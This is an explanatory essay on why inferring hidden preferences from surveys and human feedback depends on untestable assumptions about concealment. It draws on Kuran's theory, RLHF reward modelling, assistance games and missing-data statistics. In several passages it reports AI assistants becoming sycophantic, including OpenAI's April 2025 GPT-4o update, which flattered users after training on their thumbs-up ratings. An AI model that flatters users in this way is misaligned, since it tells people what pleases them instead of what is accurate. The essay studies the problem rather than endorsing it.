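# Why inferring concealed preferences requires an unverifiable model of how people conceal them

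## Private preferences, reported preferences and the link between them

People who answer a survey, speak up in a meeting or rate an AI system's output sometimes hide what they want. The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for stating a preference one does not hold because of perceived social pressure. Self-censorship is a milder form of hiding, in which a person withholds a preference without necessarily stating a false one. Anyone who relies on such answers, such as a government, an employer or an AI developer, has a reason to correct for what people hid. To do that, they must assume something about who hides what, how often and why, and it is not obvious where they could learn it.

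### A survey about flattery

Suppose a company asks 1,000 people whether they like an AI assistant to flatter them, and 200 say yes and 800 say no. The company wants to know how many of the 1,000 actually like flattery, so it can decide how its assistant should talk. Liking flattery is a little embarrassing to admit, so some of the 800 may like it but have said no. A few of the 200 may have said yes without meaning it, perhaps to please the interviewer.

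A person's private preference is what they want. Their reported preference is what they say, rate or signal when they know or suspect that someone will see it. The link between the two is a concealment model, an assumption about how likely each report is given the private preference and the setting. The setting matters because the same person may give one answer to a colleague and another on an anonymous web form. For a yes-or-no question in a single setting, the model consists of two numbers. The hiding rate is the share of people with the private preference who deny it, and the false-claim rate is the share of people without it who claim it.

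Even taking people at their word, and concluding that 200 of them like flattery, requires a concealment model. That model assumes either that both rates are zero or that the two kinds of error cancel out. If a company instead assumes that half of the people who like flattery deny it, and that nobody else claims to like it, it will conclude from the same 200 yeses that 400 people like it. Without a concealment model, the company can conclude only that 200 people said yes, which does not answer its question.

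Taking people at their word assumes that nobody hides their preferences. This is a useful convention because it is simple and leaves analysts little room to find what they hope to find, but neither advantage is evidence that the hiding rate is zero.

The example also simplifies by supposing that each of the 1,000 people either likes flattery or does not. Researchers dispute whether there is always a private preference behind an answer. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of behavioural research to argue that people often answer without holding any opinion, or put one together on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. They cite a 1964 study in which the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly from one time to another. They also point out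 that people may mean different things by the same word, so that "helpful" means "informative" to one rater and "emotionally supportive" to another. "Flatter" has the same problem. If one respondent thinks of warm encouragement and another of insincere praise, they could give opposite answers while wanting the same assistant and hiding nothing.

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them, and experiments show that people's answers about it shift with the setting. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, start from an international survey in which people describing what they expect of AI mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. They then had about 400 people each talk to one of four versions of the same assistant, about either contested policies or a draft email. In a separate test, in which a simulated user pushed back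 with wrong answers, the version instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement was 81.9% accurate, against 59.6% for the version with no special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. Yet the human participants rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others.

Other experiments also found a preference for sycophantic answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people held short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% picked the sycophantic one to keep talking to. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to.

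These results fall well short of showing that people like flattery and will not admit it. The survey about truthfulness and the ratings come from separate studies, so they do not show that anyone said one thing and preferred another. People who gave a low mark for respect may have been objecting to tone. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, the openly sycophantic versions did not score significantly better than the ordinary assistant. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports something closer to the opposite. In its experiment with 1,500 participants, people who talked to an assistant instructed to be more sycophantic than usual found it less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann caution that this does not mean users dislike sycophancy as such, since existing assistants may already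 supply about as much of it as people want.

All of these experiments collected ratings and choices from people who knew they were taking part in research. Estimating from the results how many people hide a liking for flattery would require the same assumption that the survey needed. Researchers would have to assume what a high rating or a choice of assistant expresses, and how it relates to what the same people would say if asked outright.

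### How AI systems learn from human feedback

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to shape the manner of many AI assistants. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements of its outputs, most often by asking a person which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly.

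The second step rests on an assumption about how preferences turn into judgements. The usual reward model gives each answer a score, r, and the developers assume that a person who compares answers A and B will choose A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater is equally likely to choose A or B if A and B have equal scores, and has about an 88% chance of choosing A if A's score is two points higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The model allows for raters who waver or make mistakes, but it has no separate term for raters who consistently lean one way because of how a choice would look.

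Raters who censor themselves do so when they compare answers, before the reward model is trained. A rater might enjoy a flattering answer more but pick the plain one because she feels a serious person ought to prefer it. The developers' data then record a preference for the plain answer. If enough raters do the same, the reward model will score plain answers higher, and the assistant will move away from something its raters wanted. Training won't reveal the problem, because the formula fits these choices as well as it would fit sincere ones.

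Paid raters usually work from written instructions, and Lambert lists it as an open question whether they follow those instructions or their own values. There is also evidence that people change their behaviour when they know that a machine will learn from it. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) ran five studies with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. Participants altered their decisions to instil the habits they wanted in an AI. They did this to teach the AI, not out of embarrassment, but their decisions still no longer showed what they would have done otherwise. In a follow-up, *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) warn that a notice about AI training may itself alter behaviour, and that those who consent may differ from those who refuse.

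Training on user feedback can also make a model too flattering. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and made it markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward signal, which may have combined with other changes to cause the problem. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Users need not have concealed anything, but OpenAI had in effect stopped treating a thumbs-up as a sign of what users want and started treating it as a sign of what pleases them at the time. How far the episode generalises is uncertain. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports a new grading of three collections of human preference data, in which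 the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the widest margins often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) write in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that approximating a person's unobservable reward function requires assuming "implicitly or explicitly, a model of human preferences". In their example, a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for every coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal. A person watches two short stretches of driving and says which is better. Under one standard model, people prefer the stretch that earned more points, while under another they prefer the one with the better decisions. For some pairs the two models predict opposite choices, so the same answer would teach a system different things about what the person values, depending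 on which model it assumes.

The proposed remedy is to train people or reword the question so that their answers fit the model better, and it partly worked. Participants trained to follow a given model did so closely. In a follow-up experiment, participants had to apply their training in a new domain and failed to conform to one of the models, possibly because the task tired them. Training may make an assumption more accurate for the people who receive it, but it doesn't help with feedback that a company has already collected from untrained people.

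Much of the theory assumes that people report their preferences truthfully. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reviews recent work that applies voting theory to combining many people's feedback, and finds that all of it makes this assumption.

### Value uncertainty

A second approach to learning what people want, called value uncertainty, treats human values as unknown and human behaviour as evidence about them, instead of giving the system a fixed target. In the best-known version, the assistance game, the person's standards determine how well both the person and the machine do, but the machine does not know those standards at the outset. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) explains the appeal for safety: a machine that is unsure what people value, and treats their decision to switch it off as information, can have reason to leave the off-switch working.

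This seems to be the right way to treat the 200 yeses. A system of this kind would start with a range of estimates of how many people like flattery and revise them using the survey, without ever treating 20% as final. But the revision depends on how likely a yes is from someone who likes flattery and how likely it is from someone who doesn't, and those two probabilities are the concealment model again. Research on assistance games makes the same point more generally. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that the machine's change of belief after an action depends on the person's entire policy, which is the rule for how they would act for each thing they might want. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the assistant sees what the person does but never the preference behind it, and the person's policy maps private preferences to actions. When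 the action is a survey answer, such a policy specifies who conceals what.

Uncertainty about values may not cover everything in doubt. A utility function ranks outcomes by how much a person values them, and *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether the person has one at all. This objection resembles the dispute about whether every answer has a private preference behind it.

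A system can be uncertain about human values and still depend on a firm assumption about how people reveal them. It is unclear whether the system can correct evidence that people have censored.

Private preferences cannot be inferred from reported preferences alone. Any correction relies on a model of how people conceal their preferences, and models with very different estimates of how much people hide can fit exactly the same feedback. Choosing between them requires another kind of evidence or somebody's judgement.

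"Unverifiable" here means only that the feedback itself cannot test the concealment model. Other evidence might. If the same 1,000 people voted on flattery by secret ballot, or if the company had records of how they set up their assistants at home, the results could count for or against a particular hiding rate. Using that evidence would still require assumptions, for example that people vote more honestly than they answer surveys, or that they choose their settings with nobody else in mind.

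## What counts as concealing a preference

A person who denies liking flattery may be embarrassed, polite, undecided or trying to influence what the company does next. Only some of these people are concealing anything. The best-known theory of why people conceal preferences is Kuran's. *Chameleon voters and public choice* (Kuran, 1987) models a society that votes in the open while pressure groups compete for support. People choose which policy to advocate by weighing their private preference, how others will treat them, and the satisfaction of integrity. They falsify their preferences when they gain more than they lose by doing so, so a policy that few people privately favour can win strong public support.

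Kuran developed the theory in his 1995 book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*. *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies* (Rasmusen, 1996) explains it with a scale of policies from 0 to 100. Suppose a person most prefers the policy at 30. Their intrinsic utility, which comes from the outcome itself, is highest at 30. Kuran assumes that their expressive utility, which comes from asserting their individuality, is highest there too. Their reputational utility, which comes from how other people respond to what they say, may be highest at 70. Someone who cares little about reputation will say 30, someone who cares only about reputation will say 70, and most people will say something in between. On a scale, people can falsify their preferences by degrees, which a hiding rate for a yes-or-no question cannot show.

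### When people hide and when they pretend

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, gives a simpler version in which each person's voice is too small to affect the outcome. The outcome therefore drops out of the decision, and a person chooses what to say by maximising

R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|).

Here x is the private preference and y the public one, both between 0 and 1. R is the value of reputation, which grows with the share of people who publicly take the same side. N is the value of integrity, which shrinks as y moves away from x. Kuran also assumes everyone ends up publicly backing one of the two extremes.

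The flattery survey can illustrate how this works, with invented values. Let x run from 0 for someone who hates flattery to 1 for someone who loves it, and let S be the share of people whom everyone expects to say yes. Suppose that saying yes brings S in reputation and x in integrity, while saying no brings 1 − S and 1 − x. A person will say yes if

S + x > (1 − S) + (1 − x),

which simplifies to x > 1 − S. If everyone expects 20% to say yes, only people above 0.8 will do so. If the 1,000 respondents lie evenly along the scale, that makes 200 people, and the expectation comes true. But 500 of them are above 0.5 and lean towards liking flattery, so 300 of those 500 have denied it, a hiding rate of 60%.

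If everyone had expected 70% to say yes, 700 of the same 1,000 people would have said yes. Nobody who likes flattery would have denied it, and 200 of the 500 who lean against it would have claimed to like it, a false-claim rate of 40%. Every expectation confirms itself with these particular values, but not in general. More generally, the hiding rate and the false-claim rate depend on what people expect others to say, so they are not fixed traits of a population. People with mild preferences give way sooner than people with strong ones.

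Rasmusen doubts the part of the theory about self-expression. He points out that many people have no wish to express themselves, and that someone who likes 30 but wants to stand out might shout "100" because everyone else likes 30 too. If he is right, people freed from social pressure would not necessarily tell the truth.

### Withholding, performing and voting in private

Kuran distinguishes self-censorship, which is passive, from preference falsification, which is a performance meant to give others a particular impression. Someone who changes the subject when flattery comes up is censoring themselves. Someone who likes flattery but says they can't stand it is falsifying their preference.

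All 1,000 people in the flattery survey answered yes or no, so none of them withheld an answer. A "prefer not to say" option might have turned some of the false noes into silence. An analyst can see that an answer is missing but can't tell a false no from a true one. The same problem arises when a company makes raters choose between two AI answers without letting them skip. People can also conceal a preference without staying silent or lying. Loury (1994), in *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse*, describes audiences that read between the lines for a speaker's deepest commitments, and speakers who expect this and edit their words accordingly. He thinks we should expect euphemism and platitude in such a climate.

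Surveys that ask people about their own concealment can mix these behaviours together. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* describes confidential interviews with 1,452 students at Northwestern University and the University of Michigan. 78% said they censored themselves about gender identity, and more than 80% said they had submitted classwork that misrepresented their views to match a professor's. 88% said they had at some time pretended to be more progressive than they were, to get on socially or academically. A student who pretended only once counts towards the 88%, so the figure does not show how many students hide their views on any particular question. The students' answers are also a kind of reported preference, and some students may have had reasons to overstate or understate how much they pretend.

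A voter whose favourite candidate cannot win may vote strategically for a less-liked one. Kuran does not count this as falsification, because the booth is private and the voter faces no social pressure. It isn't self-censorship either, since the voter has not withheld a vote. But anyone who inferred the voter's favourite candidate from the ballot would still be wrong.

Strategic voting shows a difference between two of Kuran's definitions of private preferences. His 1987 article defines them as the preferences people would express in a secret ballot. In a passage from his 1995 book, quoted by Econlib, a private preference "is what he would express in the absence of social pressures". A strategic voter votes for someone other than their favourite even without social pressure. With only two options, as in the flattery survey, the definitions usually give the same result, because voting for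 the option one likes less does nothing to help the option one prefers.

### Politeness, instructions, deference and having no opinion

A guest who praises a dull meal so that the host won't think them rude is falsifying a preference. The case is less clear if the guest only wants to spare the host's feelings. Kuran does not treat hiding bad news from a dying patient as preference falsification, because the lie conceals a fact, not a wish. The guest does conceal a wish for better food, but may feel no pressure to do so. Polite praise may also mislead no one. If the host already takes "lovely" to mean "fine", an analyst who marks the praise down further would be correcting it twice.

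A paid rater may prefer a flattering answer and still mark it down because the written guidelines tell her to. She has concealed nothing if the company asked her whether the answer meets the guidelines. If the company then treats her choices as a record of what she likes, it is misreading them. Adjusting them to match her own taste would undo the work it paid for. But a company may not know whether its raters followed the guidelines or their own values, which Lambert raises as an open question.

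Deference can look like conformity and still be sincere. Rasmusen's example is a group in a Korean restaurant that lets one person choose the dishes. The others go along because they trust that person's judgement more than their own, and they may have no wish to impress anyone. He also recounts the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiment, in which people had to say which lines were the same length after the experimenter's confederates had given an obviously wrong answer. Some of the real subjects repeated it. Those who doubted their own eyes were reporting what they had come to believe, while those who were afraid of standing out were concealing what they believed. No one can tell from the answers alone which subjects were sincere. Kuran argues that years of concealment can change what people believe, which makes it even harder to distinguish concealment from sincerity.

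People without an opinion have nothing to conceal. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many survey answers come from such people, and researchers have ways of looking for them. The two rates don't distinguish these people from liars, because they measure mismatches between reports and preferences, whatever the cause. Someone who has never thought about flattery and says yes to get through the survey has claimed a preference they lack, which adds to the false-claim rate.

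### Feedback given to steer a system

Rasmusen observes that someone who hopes to influence a decision might exaggerate or play down their position, even if this does their reputation some harm. Kuran's 1989 model leaves out this motive because one person among many has no effect on the outcome. But a person training an AI system may reasonably think their answers do affect the outcome.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, studied such steering with the ultimatum game, in which refusing a proposed split leaves both players with nothing. In one experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from other people. About half the participants learned that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and a picture of a webcam reminded them of this. They rejected offers of $3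 or less more often than the control group did, but the groups did not differ significantly on offers of $4 or more.

To test whether these participants were simply investing in better offers later, the researchers ran another experiment with about 335 people and told one group that only other people would face the AI they trained. This group also rejected more low offers than the control group, and its acceptance rate did not differ significantly from that of people training an AI for themselves. Participants gave up very little by refusing, since they received only a small percentage of one randomly chosen round. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might be less willing to give up money if more were at stake.

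In five experiments that Treiman and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, participants played again after being told that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one earlier still rejected unfair offers more often than those who had not. The researchers conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit. If so, a developer could not see people's usual behaviour simply by turning off the training and watching what they did next.

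The reason people did this is less certain. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, the researchers ran five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 participants each but did not ask about specific motives. Kool suggested that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences, and that the experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

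If people refused offers to steer the AI, calling them dishonest would be misleading. A person who refuses $2 to teach fairness has sincerely shown how they want the AI to behave, but their refusal is a poor guide to whether they would normally take the money. A developer could use the refusals as they are to train an AI to make fair proposals, but would need to correct them before using them to predict which offers people will accept.

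### One answer, several corrections

The correct figure in the flattery survey depends on why people said no. Consider 100 of the 800 people who said no, and suppose the other 900 respondents answered truthfully. (Again, the figures are invented.) If all 100 like flattery but were embarrassed to say so, the company should correct its figure from 200 to 300. If they used to like flattery but a psychologist's advice changed their minds, 200 is correct. If they have no opinion, the best description may be that 200 of the 900 people with a view like flattery, or about 22%.

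Suppose 200 people in a company's survey about flattery say yes and 800 say no, but 100 of those who say no enjoy flattery and hope their answers will make the company's assistant more candid. The company should count 300 people if it wants to know who enjoys flattery, and 200 if it wants to know who would like its assistant to flatter them. The survey results would be the same if the 100 had said no out of embarrassment. The company could ask people why they said no, but those too embarrassed to admit they like flattery might also hide their embarrassment.

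### Groups that hide in opposite directions

People may also disagree about which answer is embarrassing. In an invented example, a company surveys 500 engineers, who consider it vain to like flattery, and 500 sales staff, who consider it sour to dislike it. In each group, 200 people (40%) say they like flattery, but 300 of the engineers (60%) and only 100 of the sales staff (20%) actually do.

The overall figure is right, since 400 people said yes and 400 people like flattery, but both group figures are wrong by 20 percentage points. If people misreport only to avoid an embarrassing answer, 100 of the 300 engineers who like flattery denied it, a hiding rate of one third. Of the 400 sales staff who don't like it, 100 claimed to, a false-claim rate of one quarter. A company that relied on the survey would give both groups the same assistant, which would flatter the engineers too little and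 the sales staff too much.

Correcting everyone in the same direction could make the errors worse. If the company learned the engineers' hiding rate and applied it to all 1,000 people, it would conclude that 60% of each group likes flattery. That figure would be right for the engineers, but even further off for the sales staff, and wrong for the total. A secret ballot of all 1,000 might not expose the problem unless the company counted the two groups separately, because the honest total would also be 40%.

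Hatz and Randahl (2024), in *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups*, call such a difference in the direction of bias "non-uniform polarity". One of their examples is the claim that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election. Democrats may be reluctant to admit believing it, and Republicans to admit disbelieving it. Hatz and Randahl simulated the consequences for list experiments, which ask people how many statements on a list apply to them but not which ones. Half the respondents see a list with a sensitive statement added, and the difference between the two halves' average counts estimates the share of respondents it applies to.

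Each simulated survey had 2,000 respondents in two groups, and the sensitive statement was true of 25% of each group. People in the main group were reluctant to admit it. The other group was reluctant to deny it in some simulations and had no reason to hide anything in others. Hatz and Randahl varied the size of this other group from zero to half the sample and ran each set-up 1,000 times.

To estimate how much people hide, researchers commonly compare a list estimate with answers to a direct question. In the simulations, this gap shrank quickly towards zero as the other group grew, and it shrank most when the two groups hid in opposite directions. The list estimate stayed accurate because the simulated respondents answered honestly when the list protected them. But methods that combine it with the direct answers, which assume that nobody falsely admits to the sensitive trait, generally overestimated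 the share of people with the trait when the groups' biases were opposed.

A standard test of the assumptions behind list experiments consistently detected a problem once the group with the opposite bias made up about a quarter of the sample. It did not show which assumption had failed, and it missed the cases in which the other group had nothing to hide. According to Hatz and Randahl, no diagnostic test for non-uniform polarity exists. Researchers can estimate the bias in each group separately, but list experiments are often too noisy for those estimates to be reliable.

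This is a simulation, so it shows what opposite biases would do but not how common they are. Earlier studies found apparent differences by party, education and gender, but none large enough to be statistically significant evidence that groups were hiding their preferences in opposite directions. Hatz and Randahl suspect that some researchers ran into the problem, took it for a failed experiment and never published. They advise researchers to work out before a survey which groups might be embarrassed by which answer and, where possible, to word the question so that at least one group has nothing to hide.

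## Why one set of answers fits many accounts of what is hidden

In the flattery survey, the share of people who say yes depends on three quantities: the share who like flattery (p), the hiding rate (h) and the false-claim rate (f). People who like flattery and admit it make up p(1 − h) of the respondents. People who don't like it but claim to make up (1 − p)f. The share saying yes, q, is therefore

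q = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)f.

The company sees only q, which is 20%, and wants to know p. Rearranging the equation gives

p = (q − f) / (1 − h − f),

unless h and f add up to exactly 1. In that case people who like flattery are no more likely to say yes than people who don't, and the answers carry no information about p.

One equation cannot determine three unknowns, so the company has to supply values for two of them. The values in every row below produce 200 yeses and 800 noes from 1,000 people. All the figures about flattery in this section are invented.

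| Concealment model | h | f | Share who like flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers honestly | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Half of those who like flattery deny it | 0.5 | 0 | 40% |
| Three quarters of those who like it deny it | 0.75 | 0 | 80% |
| People hide and falsely claim in equal numbers | 0.4 | 0.1 | 20% |
| Nobody likes flattery, but a fifth claim to | – | 0.2 | 0% |
| Everyone reverses their answer | 1 | 1 | 80% |

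In the third row, 800 people like flattery and 600 of them deny it, which adds 600 false noes to the 200 true ones. In the last row, 800 people like flattery and all of them say no, while the 200 who dislike it all say yes. The company needs grounds other than the answers to rule out this complete reversal, even though it seems absurd in a survey about flattery. The same problem appears in the no-free-lunch theorem.

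More answers would only make the estimate of q more precise. If the 1,000 respondents are a random sample from a large population, the usual 95% margin of error on the 20% is about 2.5 percentage points. With a million respondents, it falls below 0.1 points. A company that assumes everyone answers honestly would be almost certain that 20% of the population like flattery, while a company that assumes half of those who like it hide it would be almost certain of 40%. Similarly, an AI developer that collects more thumbs-up ratings only learns more precisely how often users press the button.

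The answers do rule out some concealment models. If nobody falsely claims to like flattery, the hiding rate cannot be 90%, because at most 100 people would then have said yes. If 600 people had said yes, the company would also have had to reject the model in which half of those who like flattery hide it and nobody falsely claims to like it. But the models that fit the actual answers still allow every value of p from 0% to 100%.

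### What restrictions on misreporting can narrow

A company that won't assume exact values for h and f can make weaker assumptions and accept a range for p. If people sometimes hide a liking for flattery but never fake one, then f = 0 and p = 0.2 / (1 − h), which lies between 20% and 100%. If the company also assumes that no more than half of those who like flattery deny it, p lies between 20% and 40%. Statisticians call a quantity like this partially identified, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind would only narrow it to a range.

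Mondal and Wang (2024), in *Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes*, derive such ranges for yes-or-no survey answers. They cite research on a US food stamp programme that found misreporting rates from 23% in one national survey to 50% in another. Their basic assumption is that h and f add up to no more than 1, so that people who have the trait are at least as likely to report it as people who don't. This excludes complete reversal, where the rates add up to 2, but not the 80% that reversal implied, because a hiding rate of 75% leads to the same figure. In the flattery survey, the assumption alone allows any value of p from 0% to 100%.

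Capping both rates helps more. If h is at most 0.5 and f is at most 0.1, p must lie between about 11% and 40%. Mondal and Wang suggest that such caps could come from earlier studies, official records or theory. They also consider assuming that people without the trait misreport no more often than people with it, which seems reasonable for anything embarrassing. But when only 20% say yes, this assumption excludes no value of p. Suppose just 10 of the 1,000 people like flattery, and about 19% of each group misreport. Around 8 of the 10 would say yes, and so would around 192 of the other 990. Most of the yeses would be false despite the low rate of false claims, because so many more people lack the trait than have it.

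Another way to narrow the range is to find something that changes what people want but not how they report it. Mondal and Wang give the example of a lottery that decides who is eligible for a training programme. The lottery affects who takes part but probably not who lies about it. Suppose the flattery company had picked 200 of its 1,000 respondents by lottery to use a flattering assistant for a month, and afterwards 120 of them (60%) said yes, as did 80 of the other 800 (10%). If both groups have the same h and f, each group's share of yeses must lie between f and 1 − h. So f is at most 10% and h at most 40%, which means that between 11% and 33% of all 1,000 people like flattery.

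That is a large improvement on 0% to 100%, but it assumes that the month of flattery changed people's tastes without making them more willing to admit them. If the flattery also made them less embarrassed, the two groups hide their tastes at different rates and the calculation fails.

Mondal and Wang's other method uses something that changes how people report their preferences but not the preferences themselves, such as the style of interview. The analyst must know which setting produces more truthful answers. Mondal and Wang suppose that people are more truthful in person than by email, but for an embarrassing question the opposite seems at least as likely.

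A company could test some of these assumptions. Suppose it randomly assigns people to settings in which it believes they answer increasingly truthfully. If people only hide a true yes and never falsely claim one, the share saying yes cannot fall as answers become more truthful. A drop from 30% to 20%, beyond what chance would explain, would show that at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which one.

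If people may also make false claims, contradictions are harder to find. With two settings, no pair of results could produce one. With three settings, a large enough swing could, such as results of 10%, then 50%, then 10%. The first result limits the false-claim rate in the middle setting to 10%, which puts p at 44% or more. The middle result limits the hiding rate in the last setting to 50%, which contradicts this by putting p at 20% or less.

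A single survey cannot test the assumptions behind the range of 20% to 40%, because any share of yeses, from none to all, is compatible with f = 0 and h at most 0.5. The company would never learn from the answers that it had set the cap on h too low.

The choice of assumption can reverse the direction of an estimated effect. Mondal and Wang use a 1976 US survey, in which about 27% of 3,613 people reported attending college, to study how family background affects attendance. An established method, which assumes that misreporting rates are the same for everyone and that unobserved influences follow a normal distribution, implied that having more educated parents made college less likely. Their own method, which lets misreporting vary with people's characteristics, gave the opposite result. They prefer their result partly because the other conflicts with economic intuition, which is a sensible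 reason but doesn't come from the survey answers.

### When people stay silent

Refusing to answer creates less uncertainty than lying, because an analyst can count the refusals. Suppose the company runs the survey again with a "prefer not to say" option. This time 160 people say yes, 640 say no and 200 decline to answer, and everyone who answers tells the truth. Then between 160 and 360 people like flattery, so p is between 16% and 36%. In the original survey, where people may have lied in either direction, p could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

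To get from a range to a single figure, the company needs an assumption about who stays silent. Statisticians call answers "missing at random" if, among people who have revealed the same things, the chance of silence doesn't depend on the withheld answer. This could be true even if daily users of AI assistants declined more often than other people, as long as daily users who like flattery declined as often as those who don't. Answers are "missing not at random" if silence still depends on the withheld answer, as it would if people declined because they were embarrassed to say yes.

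The observed answers to a survey can't show whether people's silence on a question depends on the answer they would have given. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) prove this in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*. For every model in which silence depends on the unseen answer, they show how to build another in which it does not, and which fits the observed answers exactly as well.

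One model of the flattery survey attributes every refusal to embarrassment. In this model, 360 people like flattery, 200 of them decline to answer, and nobody else declines. It fits the survey perfectly because it yields 160 yeses, 640 noes and 200 refusals. The model has three parts: the number of people who decline, the split between yes and no among those who answer, and the same split among those who decline. The survey provides evidence about the first two, but the third, in this case 100% yes, comes only from the model.

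We can replace that split with the one found among people who answered, which is 20% yes. In the new model, 200 people like flattery, and everyone has a 20% chance of declining, whatever they want. It also yields 160 yeses, 640 noes and 200 refusals, so nothing observable has changed, but the estimate of p has fallen from 36% to 20%. With several questions, the replacement draws on each person's other answers, and the calculation can become much harder. Molenberghs and colleagues show that exactly one counterpart still exists.

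Researchers sometimes fit both kinds of model and report that the one with embarrassed silence fits better. They may have found that one particular missing-at-random model fits badly, but the theorem implies that another will fit just as well as the model they preferred. Molenberghs and colleagues accept that one explanation can fit the data better than others within a chosen family of models, and that the counterpart they construct usually lies outside the conventional families. An analyst could therefore make progress given strong reasons, independent of the fit, to believe in a particular family.

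They illustrate the theorem with a survey of 2,074 people that the Slovenian government commissioned about a month before a plebiscite on independence. Many respondents answered "don't know" to at least one question. Officials counted anyone who stayed at home as a no, so the important figure was the share of people who would both turn out and vote for independence. That share was 69.4% if every "don't know" was treated as a no and 90.4% if every one was treated as a yes. Nine models with different assumptions about the "don't knows" gave estimates from 74.1% to 89.2%.

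Four of the nine models reproduced the observed answers exactly, yet gave very different estimates of how the undecided would have answered. All four had the same missing-at-random counterpart, which estimated that 89.2% would turn out and vote yes. In the plebiscite, 88.5% did. Molenberghs and colleagues regard this as support for using missing-at-random models as the main analysis. The result is encouraging for this survey, but only the vote could show which estimate was close. It is also weak evidence about more embarrassing questions, since "don't know" may have been a sincere answer a month before the plebiscite.

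Analysts often respond with sensitivity analysis, in which they vary the untestable assumption and see how much the result changes. In the flattery survey, p is 20% if 20% of the silent people like flattery, and 26% if half of them do. The textbook section *Nonignorable missing data* works through a similar case with blood pressure, in which the chance of a missing reading rises from zero at the highest pressures to 35% at the lowest. The missing readings then average about 13 points lower than the recorded ones, but the overall average changes by only 1.6 points because 12% of the readings are missing.

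The same text warns against testing extreme scenarios for their own sake and advises analysts to choose plausible ones with people who know the subject. It says there is "no purely statistical solution" to missing data of this kind.

### Bayesian updating without identification

A company might try to avoid choosing a single concealment model by assigning probabilities to several and updating them on the survey answers. Suppose it gives equal probability to two models, one in which everyone is honest (h = 0) and one in which half of those who like flattery deny it (h = 0.5). In both models, nobody who dislikes flattery claims to like it. Before the survey, the company considers every value of p from 0% to 100% equally likely under either model.

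Under the honest model, the share of people saying yes could be anything from 0% to 100%, with every value equally likely. Under the concealment model, it can only be between 0% and 50%, because half of those who like flattery will say no. The same total probability is spread over half the range, so each value in that range, including the observed 20%, is twice as likely as under the honest model. By Bayes' rule, the company should now put the odds of concealment at 2 to 1.

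The odds reach this level quickly. They are about 1.9 to 1 after ten answers, two of them yes, and practically 2 to 1 after 1,000 answers with 20% yes. A million more answers at the same rate would leave them there. The company would be two-thirds confident that people are hiding something, although both models fit the answers perfectly.

The 2 to 1 odds come entirely from what the company believed about p beforehand. The answers fit the honest model if p is 20% and the concealment model if p is 40%, and the company had considered those two values equally likely. If it had instead thought high values of p increasingly implausible, with a prior density proportional to (1 − p)³ and a mean of 20%, the odds would have settled at about 0.84 to 1, slightly in favour of honesty.

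Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, gives the general rule that as data accumulate, the odds between two models approach the prior odds multiplied by a fixed ratio. That ratio compares the two models' prior densities at the true value of whatever the data can identify, which in the flattery survey is q. If one model's density there is zero, the data refute it, as 600 yeses would have refuted the concealment model. If both densities are above zero, some uncertainty about which model is right remains no matter how much data is collected.

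Gustafson's main example shows how easily someone could mistake this ratio for evidence. In a study of HIV prevalence, 787 people gave blood, and the results were 699 negative, 52 positive and 36 missing. He compared a model in which results were missing at random with one in which infected people's results could be missing more or less often than other people's. He used priors that look neutral for both models. The data favoured missing at random by a factor of 3.73, even though that assumption is untestable.

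The factor depends only on how many results were missing, not on whose they were. The more flexible model's prior gave a low probability to so small a share of missing results, so the small share counted against that model. If half the results had been missing in a very large study, the same priors would have favoured the flexible model by 3 to 2.

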